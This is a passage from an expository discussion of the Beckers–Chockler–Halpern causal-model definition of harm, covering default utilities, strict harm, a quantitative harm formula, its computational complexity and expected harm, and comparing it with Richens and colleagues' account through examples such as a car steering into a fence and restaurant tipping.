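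In general, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default, and that a definition should allow for this. The reply works well for tipping. An American and a European can agree that the waiter got nothing and on how much better off a tip would have made him. They disagree only about the default, which here is what a waiter should be able to count on.

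Beckers and colleagues also say that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can be understood as using different default utilities. Suppose that a doctor can only end the patient's life or let it go on, and that death has a utility of 0.2 for the patient. If further life in pain has a utility of 0.1, the alternative was worse, so H2 fails and the doctor did no harm whatever the default. The default matters only if further life has a utility above 0.2. The two sides can therefore be disagreeing about the default only if both accept that the patient would have been better off alive. Most defenders of euthanasia would deny this, so their disagreement with opponents is about the utility function. If the doctor could also have relieved the pain and raised the patient's utility to 0.5, H2 holds and the two sides can disagree about the default.

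The other example is the patient who dies because a hospital's software overlooked an operable tumour. Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death 0. If the default is survival, using the software instead of a human reader harmed the patient, as the family claims. For the default to support the hospital's view that the patient was not harmed, it would have to be 0. Then nothing that led to this patient's death could count as harm, including a careless surgeon's mistake. A default equal to the average result under the hospital's policy would still imply harm, because this patient did far worse than average.

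The hospital's actual argument is that only outcomes possible under its policy are fair comparisons. This removes the human reader from the alternatives, so H2 fails. The dispute is therefore mostly about which values X can take, as in Betty's case. Beckers and colleagues are right that their definition can represent these disagreements, but in two of their own examples the default is not the most natural way to represent them.

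### Rules for choosing the baseline

Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default utility, because many factors can affect it, and they know of no earlier discussion of how to choose it. Richens and colleagues, who use a default action instead, have no rule either, and each group objects to the freedom the other allows in choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues argue that a default action has little purpose if any action can serve as one. Richens and colleagues reply that the person asking the question has to supply the baseline, just as someone measuring the effect of a treatment has to say what they are comparing it with.

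Other philosophers have proposed accounts of harm that would supply a default utility. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, argues that an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. In the BCH definition, this would mean setting d to the person's utility just before the event. The match is not exact, because Zhou means worse off in some respect, while Beckers and colleagues compare whole outcomes. On Zhou's account, Veronica could have harmed Betty in one respect, by leaving her with a broken arm, even if the rescue was good for Betty overall.

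A second possible rule is a fixed list of bad states. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who counts it as harm to cause someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. They argue that such accounts amount to choosing a level of utility and treating everything below it as bad. The default utility, in their view, is a similar threshold, except that it varies from case to case. Richens and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because someone who steals half of your lottery winnings has arguably harmed you, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

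Beckers and colleagues themselves seem to rely on what a person could reasonably expect. The table compares the three rules on cases where H2 holds.

| Case | Default is the person's previous state | Default is a fixed threshold for bad states | Default is what the person could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Batman buys no clubs for his caddy this year | No harm | No harm | Harm |
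| An American waiter gets no tip | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| A thief takes half of a lottery prize | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Ana's plants die and nobody had promised to water them | Harm | No harm | No harm |

A historical baseline is easy to apply, and it gives the common verdict on the golf clubs without judging what Robin deserves. It works less well when someone prevents a benefit. A thief who intercepts a worker's wages before she receives them leaves her no worse off than the day before. The baseline also counts the neighbour's failure to water Ana's plants as harm, even without a promise, because the plants were alive when she left. Zhou defends the account against objections that others have considered fatal, but adopting it here would mean giving up the verdicts on the caddy and the waiter.

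A default based on expectation gives the verdicts that Beckers and colleagues want, but "expectation" can mean either what usually happens or what a person has a right to. If an employer has underpaid a worker for years, she will expect the same low wage next month, so a default based on what usually happens would make the next underpayment harmless. A default based on rights avoids this, but then we have to know what people owe one another before we can say who harmed whom, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm is morally neutral.

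*Quantifying Harm* gives an example in which habit does lower the default. A doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or can operate, which will probably cure the patient but might kill them. For a patient who finds anything short of normal health unacceptable, the default is 1, so prescribing the medication counts as harm if the operation would have succeeded. For a patient who has become used to taking the medication, *Quantifying Harm* treats 0.5 as a reasonable default, which makes the same prescription harmless. The lower default is plausible for someone who has accepted an illness, but less so for the underpaid worker, and we cannot determine from the model alone which case we are in.

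The extended version of *Quantifying Harm* (2026) rejects using the outcome without treatment as the default in medicine. One reason to agree is that if a patient would have died without treatment, the default would be death, and under H1 no mistake in treating that patient could count as harm.

### The gambling experiment

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern call for empirical and philosophical studies of what determines the default. They also cite one experiment as evidence that people already use defaults that depend on context. In *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*, Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) studied how the range of rewards on offer affects the value people place on each. One hypothesis was that people judge a reward relative to its surroundings, so the same dish seems worse in a good restaurant than in a bad one. The other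 was that high expectations make a reward seem more valuable, so the dish seems better in the good restaurant.

The researchers recruited 25 adults and analysed the choices of 21. Three of the others had missed more than 50 trials, and one ended the session early. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly between a sure sum of money and a gamble with equal chances of double that sum or nothing, so the two options always had the same average value. Participants completed four blocks of 140 trials. The sure sum lay between £1 and £5 in two blocks and between £2 and £6 in the other two. A panel announced the range before each block. At the end, the researchers paid out one randomly chosen result on top of a fee of £17.

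Some sums, such as £4, occurred in both ranges. On average, participants gambled on these shared sums about as often in the low blocks as in the high ones (p = 0.72). An effect of the range appeared only when Rigoli and colleagues took individual preferences into account. Twelve participants gambled more as the sums grew, and nine gambled less. Those who preferred to gamble with large sums gambled more on the shared sums when the range was low, as if £4 seemed larger there, and those who preferred to gamble with small sums did the opposite. The correlation between the two tendencies was 0.56 (p = 0.008).

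Rigoli and colleagues then fitted a model of choice in which people subtract a constant from every sum in the high range. The constant was positive across participants, though the statistical evidence was not strong (p = 0.042). This supports the hypothesis that people judge rewards relative to their surroundings. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution*, another study of gambling choices, reports a similar split, in which context had opposite effects on groups of 19 and 13 participants.

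*Quantifying Harm* interprets the result as a change in the default utility. In a low range, people would have a lower default, so the same sum would fall short of it by less. Rigoli and colleagues had explained the result as a change in the utilities themselves, and *Quantifying Harm* concedes that the data fit both explanations equally well. Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017) later proposed a theory without a default in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*. In this theory, the value of an option is the difference between the reward and what the person had predicted, weighted by how precise the prediction was.

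The experiment is good evidence that some people value money relative to what else is on offer, but weak evidence about harm. Participants chose between possible gains for themselves and could not lose money they already had. Nobody asked them whether an event had harmed anyone, so we cannot infer from the results whether people start to speak of harm below the same point from which they measure value. To find out, researchers could tell people about a customer who left a waiter no tip, vary how often the waiter's customers usually tip and whether he is owed a tip, and ask whether the customer harmed him.

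## Strict harm, and acts that prevent something worse

An event can satisfy H1 and H2 even if the person would have been worse off without it, because the better outcome in H2 may appear only when we hold some variables fixed. Intuitions about such events differ, so Beckers and colleagues add a third condition, H3, and say that an event strictly harms someone if it meets all three.

Let x′ be an alternative for which H1 and H2 hold. Let o″ be the outcome that would have followed if X had been x′, without holding anything else fixed. The new condition is:

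- H3: u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″).

In other words, switching to x′ would not have left the person worse off. An event strictly harms someone if at least one alternative satisfies H1, H2 and H3.

For a given alternative, an act causes harm but not strict harm only when u(O = o″) < u(O = o) < u(O = o′), where o′ is the better outcome in H2. This requires at least three possible outcomes, because with only two, o″ is either the actual outcome or the better one, and H3 holds. The but-for test alone must also not yield o′, because then o″ would be o′ and could not be worse than the actual outcome.

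### The car and the fence

Bob's accident meets these requirements. Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead. Let F be 1 if Bob's car steers towards the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH is 1 if it hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are:

F = C

FH = F

CH = C and not-FH

O is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if it hits neither. Bob's utility equals O.

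| | C | F | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set F to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set F to 0 and hold CH at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, so we may hold CH at 0. If we then set F to 0, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused him to be mildly injured rather than unhurt, so H2 holds. H3 fails because Bob's utility is 0 if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer could argue, as Beckers and colleagues put it, that its policy harmed Bob but was justified.

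The survey by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg includes a case with essentially the same structure, "Many Threats". They think it involves no harm, and they use it against the causal-counterfactual account, which implies that it does. They say Bontly's account avoids this result because the act did not cause the injury in the contrastive sense. Beckers and colleagues disagree, for the reason given in the last row of the table, and add that nobody can check the survey's claim without a definition of causation. Strict harm still matches the survey's verdict. Richens and colleagues use the same equations for a thief who forestalls a worse thief and for a mercy killing, two cases that people tend to judge differently.

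Beckers and colleagues call it "quite rare" for harm and strict harm to differ, and *Quantifying Harm* drops H3 for a similar reason, so its measure of harm still counts Bob's injury. But such cases are common in medicine. Suppose a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg to save a patient's life. If the model has a variable for whether the gangrene kills the patient, we can hold it at 0, remove the amputation, and get a patient with two healthy legs. If the default is full health, the amputation harmed the patient, though not strictly.

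Whether Betty's rescue counts as harm can depend on whether the model includes such a variable. In the model where Veronica could only break Betty's arm or do nothing, the rescue was harmless whatever the default. If we add a variable for whether the river pulls Betty under, the equations become the same as the car's, with the river in place of the stationary car and the broken arm in place of the fence. We can then hold fixed that the river did not pull Betty under and suppose that Veronica never touched her, which leaves Betty alive and unhurt. If being alive and unhurt is also the default, the rescue harmed her. Beckers and colleagues include this kind of variable for the car but not for Betty, and they don't explain why. The verdict on strict harm does not change, because in both models Betty drowns if Veronica does nothing.

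Philosophers draw a similar distinction between overall harm and pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Carlson (2018) gives the example of someone who saves your life but breaks your leg. On the counterfactual comparative account, the natural definition is that an event does pro tanto harm to a person if they would have been better off in some respect without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* points out that this definition fails when the Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both, since Batman would not have been better off in any respect if both had been sprayed. It also fails for Bob if the collision would have made all his injuries worse. The BCH definition still counts the fence as harm, because H2 allows a comparison with an outcome in which Bob is unhurt.

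### If the car could have alerted Bob

Bob thinks he would have escaped if the car had alerted him. To represent this, we let F take a third value, 2, which means that the car alerts him. FH is now 1 only if F is 1. If Bob is right about his driving, CH is 1 only if there is a stationary car and F is 0. If he is wrong, his car hits the stationary car whenever it does not hit the fence.

| What the car does | Bob's utility if he is right | Bob's utility if he is wrong |
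|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Steers into the fence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alerts Bob | 1 | 0 |

If Bob is right, steering into the fence rather than alerting him is a but-for cause of his injury. H3 also holds, because alerting him would have raised his utility from 0.5 to 1. The car therefore strictly harmed him, even though doing nothing would have been worse than either. If he is wrong, both alternatives would have led to the collision, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. The Joker strictly harms Batman by spraying one eye because he had a better option, as the car did if Bob is right. He could have left Batman alone.

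Beckers and colleagues say that their analysis only identifies where the disagreement comes from, and they do not try to settle who is right. One source is a factual question about Bob's driving. The other is whether alerting him counts as an option, since the manufacturer had limited the car to two actions. The manufacturer's choice to impose that limit was also a decision, and a model can include it as an event. If the car would have alerted Bob without the limit, and he would have escaped, then the manufacturer's decision strictly harmed him, even in a model where the car itself had only two options.

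This all assumes there is a fact about how Bob would have driven. In the abstract published by LSE, Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. A causal model of this kind cannot represent that possibility, because the context determines whether Bob gets past the stationary car. If Wingårdh is right, there may be no answer to whether the car strictly harmed Bob, even though the model always produces one.

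### Why the alternative would have been a strict harm

When an event harms someone without strictly harming them, Beckers and colleagues say, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. They call this an easy consequence of the definitions, and the proof is short. Suppose that X = x harms a person when compared with x′, but H3 fails. Then u(O = o″) < u(O = o) < d. Now imagine that X had been x′, so that the outcome was o″:

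- H1 holds, because u(O = o″) is below d. The default is the same as before because the context is the same.
- H2 holds, because switching X back to x gives the better outcome o without holding anything fixed.
- H3 holds, because o is the outcome of that switch and is not worse than o″.

If Bob's car had done nothing, his utility would have been 0, and steering into the fence would have raised it to 0.5. Doing nothing would therefore have strictly harmed him.

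Beckers and colleagues conclude that in such cases someone can sensibly argue that they were justified in causing harm. The strength of this argument depends on which alternatives are considered, as Bob's complaint about the alert shows. The argument also concerns only one person's utility. If the car had avoided the collision by hitting a pedestrian, it might have spared Bob, but it would have strictly harmed the pedestrian, who would have been safe if the car had done nothing.

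### Comparison with the counterfactual comparative account

The counterfactual comparative account also implies that the fence did not harm Bob when the only alternative was to do nothing. To see how far the two accounts agree, suppose that H1 holds, so the default no longer matters, and consider a single alternative x′.

| Utility if X had been x′ | Counterfactual comparative account | Strict harm |
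|---|---|---|
| Higher than the actual utility | Harm | Harm |
| Lower than the actual utility | No harm | No harm |
| Equal to the actual utility | No harm | Harm if H2 holds |

If switching would have raised the person's utility, the event is a but-for cause of a worse outcome, so H2 and H3 both hold. If switching would have lowered it, H3 fails. The two accounts can disagree only when switching would have left the person's utility unchanged. H3 then holds, and the event is a strict harm if switching while holding some variables fixed leads to a better outcome.

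Batman's heart attack is a tie in which H2 holds, so it strictly harmed him. But this verdict can change with small differences in utility. Suppose that being alive has a utility of 1, dying of a heart attack 0.01, and dying from a flaming cannonball 0, because it hurts more. Batman would then have been slightly worse off without the heart attack, so H3 fails and the heart attack did not strictly harm him. It still harmed him in the ordinary sense. Strict harm therefore solves Bradley's preemption problem only when the backup cause would have been no worse than the actual one, and ordinary harm is the better solution.

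Richens and colleagues argue that strict harm is essentially their own definition, except that it uses the largest harm over all possible default actions and adds a cut-off at the default utility. Their reason is that "H3 implies H2". This is true if switching would have raised the person's utility, but not if it would have left their utility unchanged. If Ana's neighbour forgets to water the plants and a hard frost would have killed them anyway, H3 holds because Ana's utility is the same either way. H2 fails in the model with three equations, because the plants die whatever we hold fixed. The heart attack is a strict harm, but it is not a harm under their basic definition, which holds nothing fixed. Their claim would be correct if H3 required switching to make the person better off.

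### The choice between two children

Beckers and colleagues also describe a different kind of tie, a forced choice like the one in *Sophie's Choice*. An agent, say the mother of two children, must choose which of them lives. X is 1 if she chooses the first child and 2 if she chooses the second. L₁ is 1 if the first child lives, and L₂ is 1 if the second does. She chooses the first. Her utility is 1 if both children live, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, and her default utility is 1.

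| | L₁ | L₂ | The mother's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set X to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set X to 2 and hold L₁ at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the counterfactual comparative account, her choice did not harm her, since she would have been equally badly off with the other one. On the BCH definition, her choice strictly harmed her, because she is below the default, the last row gives a better outcome, and switching would not have made her worse off. The other choice would also have strictly harmed her, so she could not have avoided strictly harming herself.

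Beckers and colleagues get this result by holding L₁ fixed. But the first child's survival is part of the outcome, and elsewhere they forbid interventions on parts of an outcome. Richens and colleagues were unsure how to read that rule because some of the examples seemed to them to ignore it. If the rule applies here, nothing can be held fixed, and the mother's choice did not harm her. A modeller could recover the original verdict by adding a variable for the act that kills each child and holding one of those variables fixed instead.

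*A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a milder case, in which Riddler says nothing to the Joker, and his silence annoys the Joker exactly as much as anything he could have said. Johansson and Risberg find it unclear whether the silence harms the Joker and suggest suspending judgement. The mother's case seems easier, because there is a better explanation of what harmed her. Both children would have lived if nobody had forced her to choose, so whoever forced her strictly harmed her. Her choice also strictly harmed the child who died. Given these harms, there is little reason to add that she harmed herself by choosing one child rather than the other.

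The verdict is harder to accept in a medical case with the same structure. A doctor has one dose of a drug that can save either of a patient's eyes, and uses it on the left. The default is that the patient keeps both eyes. If we hold fixed that the left eye survives and suppose that the doctor treated the right eye instead, the patient keeps both, although one dose can't actually save both. Without holding the left eye's survival fixed, treating the right eye would have left the patient equally well off, so H3 holds too. Under the definition, the doctor therefore strictly harmed the patient by saving an eye.

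Changing H3 to fix this would have a drawback. In both the doctor's case and Batman's, we remove an event but keep a good result of it, either that the left eye survives or that the cannonball does not kill Batman. If H3 required switching to make the person better off, the doctor would not have strictly harmed the patient, but the heart attack would not have strictly harmed Batman either.

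## The amount of harm in a known situation

Conditions H1 and H2 determine whether an event harmed someone, but not how badly. Under these conditions, an American diner who leaves a $19 tip where $20 is customary harms the waiter, as does a diner who leaves no tip. The measure in *Quantifying Harm* gives the amount of harm to one person in a known context.

### The formula

Suppose that X = x and O = o actually happened, and that X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′. Writing u(o) for u(O = o), the quantitative harm relative to this contrast is:

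max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The overall harm that X = x caused is the largest value of this quantity over all pairs of alternative x′ and outcome o′ that satisfy AC1 to AC3. If no pair satisfies them, the harm is 0.

We compare the actual utility with the inner minimum, which is the lower of the default utility and the utility of the contrasting outcome. Subtracting the actual utility from this minimum gives the shortfall, and the outer maximum stops the harm from being negative. Because we take the largest result, the harm depends on the best outcome we can reach by changing X, with other variables held at their actual values if that helps.

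Because of the minimum, the harm cannot exceed either the utility the person lost through the event or the amount by which they fall below the default. Suppose the default is 0.9 and someone ends up at 0.3, but would have had at most 0.4 without the event. The harm is 0.1, although the person is 0.6 below the default, because changing the event would have gained them only 0.1. The default limits the harm when Batman doesn't buy golf clubs for his caddy, Robin, who has a utility of 0.5 and a default of 0.6. The harm is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if Batman could also have given Robin a car and raised his utility to 0.9.

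The amount is positive exactly when the yes-or-no definition counts the event as harm, because the lower of d and u(o′) is above u(o) only if both are. These two comparisons with u(o) are the ones in H1 and H2.

Harm is measured in the same units as utility. Adding the same number to every utility and to the default leaves the harm unchanged, and doubling them all doubles the harm. We can therefore say that one event harmed a person three times as much as another, even though utilities have no natural zero.

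### Alice's tip

*Quantifying Harm* uses the example of a $100 restaurant bill. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and the default is 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary. Alice has only $5 in her wallet, the restaurant accepts tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. In a second version, she has $30. The table applies the formula to several tips.

| Tip | Waiter's utility | Harm if Alice has $5 | Harm if Alice has $30 |
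|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| $1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| $5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $20 | 0.20 | Not possible | 0 |
| $30 | 0.30 | Not possible | 0 |

If Alice has $5 in her wallet, she can raise the waiter's utility to 0.05 at most, so a $1 tip causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she gives all $5, the waiter's utility is still well below the default, but the harm is 0 because no alternative would have been better for him. If she has $30, she can reach the default, so a $5 tip causes a harm of 0.15.

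The introduction to *Quantifying Harm* describes the amount of harm, "roughly speaking", as the difference between the actual utility and the default. For the $1 tip from a wallet containing $5, that difference is 0.19, nearly five times the correct figure. The description is accurate only when the default could have been achieved.

The waiter might reply that Alice should have brought more money. A model can represent this by adding a variable for the cash she takes from home. If she would have tipped $20 had she taken $30, then taking only $5 harmed the waiter by 0.15, even though the tip itself caused no harm.

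The example also shows that minimising harm can require less than maximising utility. If Alice has $30, the waiter's utility is highest when she gives him all of it, but any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

### A misplaced bracket

In their appendix on the BCH definition, Richens and colleagues print the formula with a misplaced bracket, as max(0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))). This compares the default, a level of utility, with a difference between two levels. One proof in the 2026 extended version of the paper has the same error.

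Suppose d = 0.8, u(o′) = 1 and u(o) = 0.5. The correct formula gives min(0.8, 1) − 0.5 = 0.3, while the misprinted one gives min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5. The person's utility was only 0.3 below the default, so the harm cannot be 0.5.

The misprinted formula can also give a positive amount of harm where H1 rules harm out. When Batman keeps golf clubs that Robin had no reason to expect, d and u(o) are both 0.5 and u(o′) is 0.6. The correct amount of harm is 0, but the misprinted formula gives 0.1.

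*Quantifying Harm* shows which version is right and also explains the calculation in words. Richens and colleagues subtract in the right place when they work out the theft that Eve repaid. For a theft of K dollars from Bob, who has $1, they get max(0, min(d, 1 + K) − 1). Their objections to the measure therefore don't depend on the slip, but anyone who copies the formula into a program should check the brackets.

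### Separate thresholds for harm and benefit

Most authors, including Richens and colleagues, treat benefit as the opposite of harm. *Quantifying Harm* allows the two to have different thresholds by replacing the default d with an interval from d_h to d_b. A utility below d_h can count as harm, one above d_b can count as benefit, and one in between is neither. The harm formula uses d_h in place of d. In a restaurant, the interval could be the range of acceptable tips, with stingy tips below it and generous ones above.

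Birthday gifts show what the interval adds. Suppose a colleague can give Ruth nothing, a box of chocolates or a bicycle, with utilities for her of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.9. With a single threshold of 0.55, giving her nothing counts as a harm of 0.05, which seems wrong if the colleague owes her no present. With a single threshold of 0.5, the chocolates count as a benefit, even if everyone in the office gets a box on their birthday. An interval from 0.5 to 0.55 makes both neutral, so only the bicycle is a benefit. Its size is 0.35 if we measure benefit by the mirror image of the harm formula, max(0, u(o) − max(d_b, u(o′))).

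Someone who thinks the chocolates plainly benefit Ruth can set both thresholds at 0.5. The wider interval also has a drawback, because harms and benefits no longer add up to the change in utility. Ruth gains 0.05 if she gets chocolates instead of nothing, but this gain counts as neither a harm nor a benefit. Cost-benefit analysis needs to include such gains, and *Quantifying Harm* acknowledges that this kind of analysis often uses a single baseline.

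A more serious problem arises for people who are badly off. Pill A partly cured Barney. If the default is complete health, he is still below d_h, and so below d_b, and the pill did not benefit him. Lowering d_b enough to count the partial cure as a benefit means lowering d_h too, since d_h cannot be above d_b. But then his failure to take pill B, which would have cured him completely, no longer harmed him. With one interval for one person in one context, we can't say both that pill A benefited Barney and that skipping pill B harmed him, although both seem true. Separate thresholds for each event would solve this, but the default would then depend on the event as well as the person's situation.

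### Choosing by harm without H3

The measure leaves out H3, so it counts ordinary harm as well as strict harm. This may not matter when we judge a past event, but it does when someone uses the measure to choose an action.

In a variant of the Bob's car example, the equations and the default of 1 stay the same, but hitting the fence would leave Bob with a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The collision still has a utility of 0.

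| What the car does | Bob's utility | Best causal contrast | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the car steers, the best contrast is an unhurt Bob, as before, because we can hold fixed that the car avoided the collision. The harm is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the car does nothing, it hits the stationary car. We have no similarly good fact to hold fixed, so the best contrast is hitting the fence, and the harm is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. A car that minimised harm would therefore do nothing and let Bob suffer the worse injury.

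Beckers and colleagues give the fence a utility of 0.5, so both options do a harm of 0.5. The collision counts as less harmful whenever the fence's utility is less than halfway between that of the collision and that of being unhurt. Similarly, if life after the amputation of a gangrenous leg has a utility of 0.4, the surgeon does a harm of 0.6 by operating and 0.4 by letting the patient die.

A footnote in *Quantifying Harm* describes an optional strict version, which sets the harm to 0 whenever H3 fails. This fixes the problem in the example. Steering into the fence now scores 0, because doing nothing would have been worse for Bob. Doing nothing still scores 0.4, so the car steers into the fence.

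With more than two options, we have to check H3 separately for each alternative before taking the maximum. Suppose the car could also have hit the fence more gently, leaving Bob at 0.5. The car's actual steering causes a strict harm of 0.1 compared with that option. If we checked only that some alternative satisfies H3 and then kept the largest ordinary harm, we would get 0.6 again.

With H3 checked in this way, minimising strict harm never leads to a needlessly bad outcome for one person in a known situation, as long as no two options are equally good. It picks either the best option or one that reaches the default. The best option scores 0, because every alternative is worse and fails H3. Any other option that leaves the person below the default scores above 0, because switching to the best one would have helped. In such a case, one could skip the search for causes and maximise utility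 up to the default instead.

Ties are still a problem. The doctor with one dose of a drug can save either of a patient's eyes, or neither. Suppose that keeping both eyes has a utility of 1, keeping one 0.4 and keeping neither 0, that the default is 1, and that the model has a variable for whether the drug reaches each eye. Treating the left eye is a strict harm, as before, and its amount is 0.6 because the best contrast is two good eyes. Treating neither eye has a strict harm of 0.4, so choosing the option with the least strict harm would leave the patient blind.

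### How hard the calculation is

Given the right alternative and the right variables to hold fixed, we can easily check that an event was harmful by solving the model once and comparing utilities. Finding that alternative and those variables can be hard, because with n variables that we might hold fixed, there are 2ⁿ sets to try.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem in the class DP combines two NP questions, and its answer is "yes" exactly when the first question's answer is "yes" and the second's is "no". A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a method that quickly solves all cases of an NP-complete or DP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

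Halpern proved in 2015 that deciding actual causation under the modified definition is DP-complete. Beckers and colleagues pointed out in their first paper that deciding harm is at least as hard. We can turn any question about whether X = x caused an event into a question about harm by adding an outcome with a utility of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, and setting the default utility at 1. Then X = x did harm exactly when it caused the event, so a fast test for harm would also be a fast test for causation.

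The 2026 extended version gives the full result that deciding harm is DP-complete. The remaining half of the proof must show that the problem is in DP. H1 takes a single comparison. Checking H2 means searching for an alternative, a set of variables to hold fixed, and a better outcome, which is an NP question whose answer must be "yes". For AC3, the NP question is whether a smaller part of the event would have been enough, and the answer must be "no". If the suspected cause is a single variable, only the NP question in H2 remains.

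In 2023, *Quantifying Harm* conjectured that computing the amount of harm would be no harder than deciding whether there was harm. The extended version classifies computing the amount as FP^NP[log n]-complete. FP is the class of functions that a computer can calculate in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. The rest of the name means that the program can also get instant answers to NP questions from an imaginary device, but only to about log n of them, where n is the size of the input.

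The program needs so few questions because it can use binary search. It sorts the outcomes by utility and checks whether any allowed change to X leads to an outcome at least as good as the middle one. Each answer rules out half of the remaining outcomes. With 1,000 possible outcomes, the program finds the best causal contrast in about 10 questions, then uses the formula to calculate the harm. If the suspected cause has several parts, checking AC3 takes another question.

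We can prove that the problem is also as hard as anything in the class by turning a known hard problem into a question about harm. Suppose we want to know how many statements in a list can be true together, and the list is "P or Q", "not P" and "not Q". Let X actually be 0, and let P = X and Q = X, so P and Q are also 0. O is the number of true statements if X is 1, and 0 if X is 0. The utility is O/3 and the default is 1. Setting X to 1 also sets P and Q to 1, unless we hold them at 0.

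| Held at 0 | P | Q | True statements | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The actual utility is 0, so the harm is 2/3, which means that at most two of the three statements can be true together. The same construction works for any list of "or" statements. Finding the largest number of statements that can be true together is a standard complete problem for FP^NP[log n], so computing harm is at least as hard. The difficulty comes from choosing which variables to hold fixed, since each choice corresponds to a different combination of truth values.

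### Does this rule out large problems?

Richens and colleagues argue that the BCH definition cannot be applied in most of machine learning, where people use learning methods precisely because they can't list all the possibilities. Even their paper's simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could check them one by one. Real clinical decisions involve many more outcomes and often a sequence of actions.

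Beckers and colleagues had already replied to the general worry in their 2022 paper, where they expect people to assess harm using models that have few variables with few values, or one small model that covers many individuals, so that a computer can check every possibility. *Quantifying Harm* adds that but-for causation is often enough. The but-for test holds nothing fixed, so we need to solve the model only once for each alternative value of X.

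The reply about small models is convincing for disputes like Bob's. Apart from the steering and the outcome, his model has three variables, which gives eight sets to check. A computer that checks a million sets a second would need about a second for 20 such variables and more than 35 years for 50. These times are for checking every set. Programs for NP problems often do far better, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

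Relying on but-for causation has more serious drawbacks than *Quantifying Harm* acknowledges. Without held-fixed variables, the definition implies that Batman's heart attack did no harm, and it can no longer solve Bradley's preemption problem. But-for causation is reliable only if the modeller already knows that there was no backup cause. It also helps little with long sequences of actions, because a doctor who chooses one of five doses on each of ten days has nearly ten million possible courses of treatment.

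Continuous quantities are less of an obstacle than Richens and colleagues suggest. The papers on the BCH definition assume finitely many values, but the formula requires only the best outcome that a change in X could have produced, which one can often find without trying every dose. Suppose a patient's utility from a dose x is 1 − (x − e)², where e is the ideal dose for that patient, and the default is 1. The best alternative is x = e, so the harm from any other dose is (x − e)². This model has no variables between the dose and the outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues themselves note that held-fixed variables play no role when there is a single action and a single outcome.

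The objection is strongest for a system that must choose among many actions in a world with many interacting variables, such as a drone or a car in traffic, and weaker for a court examining one accident. Richens and colleagues' own definition avoids the search because the user supplies the default action and, if necessary, the causal paths to consider. It still requires knowing a causal model that predicts what would have happened otherwise, which they list as a limitation. In a hospital or on a road, obtaining such a model may well be harder than the computation.

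## Expected harm, weighted probabilities and harm to groups

A doctor choosing a treatment rarely knows how the patient will react to it, which in a causal model means not knowing the context. *Quantifying Harm* therefore defines expected harm as the average harm across contexts, weighted by their probabilities. If Pr(c) is the probability of context c, and h(x, c) is the harm that action x does in that context, the expected harm of x is the sum of Pr(c) × h(x, c) over all contexts. To compare two actions, we calculate this sum in two models, one where the agent always takes the first action and one where the agent always takes the second.

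### Medication or surgery

In the earlier choice between medication and surgery, medication gives the patient a utility of 0.5. Surgery gives a utility of 1 if it works and 0 if the patient dies, which happens with probability p. Surgery's expected utility is 1 − p, so it is better on average than medication if p is below 0.5.

In one context, which has probability 1 − p, the patient would survive surgery, and in the other the patient would die from it. Suppose first that the default is 1. If the patient would survive surgery, medication causes a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and surgery causes none. If the patient would die, medication is the best option and causes no harm, while surgery causes a harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The table compares these results with the figures in *Quantifying Harm*.

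| | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with default 1, by the formula | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5p |
| Expected harm with default 1, as *Quantifying Harm* gives it | 0.5 | p |
| Expected harm with default 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |

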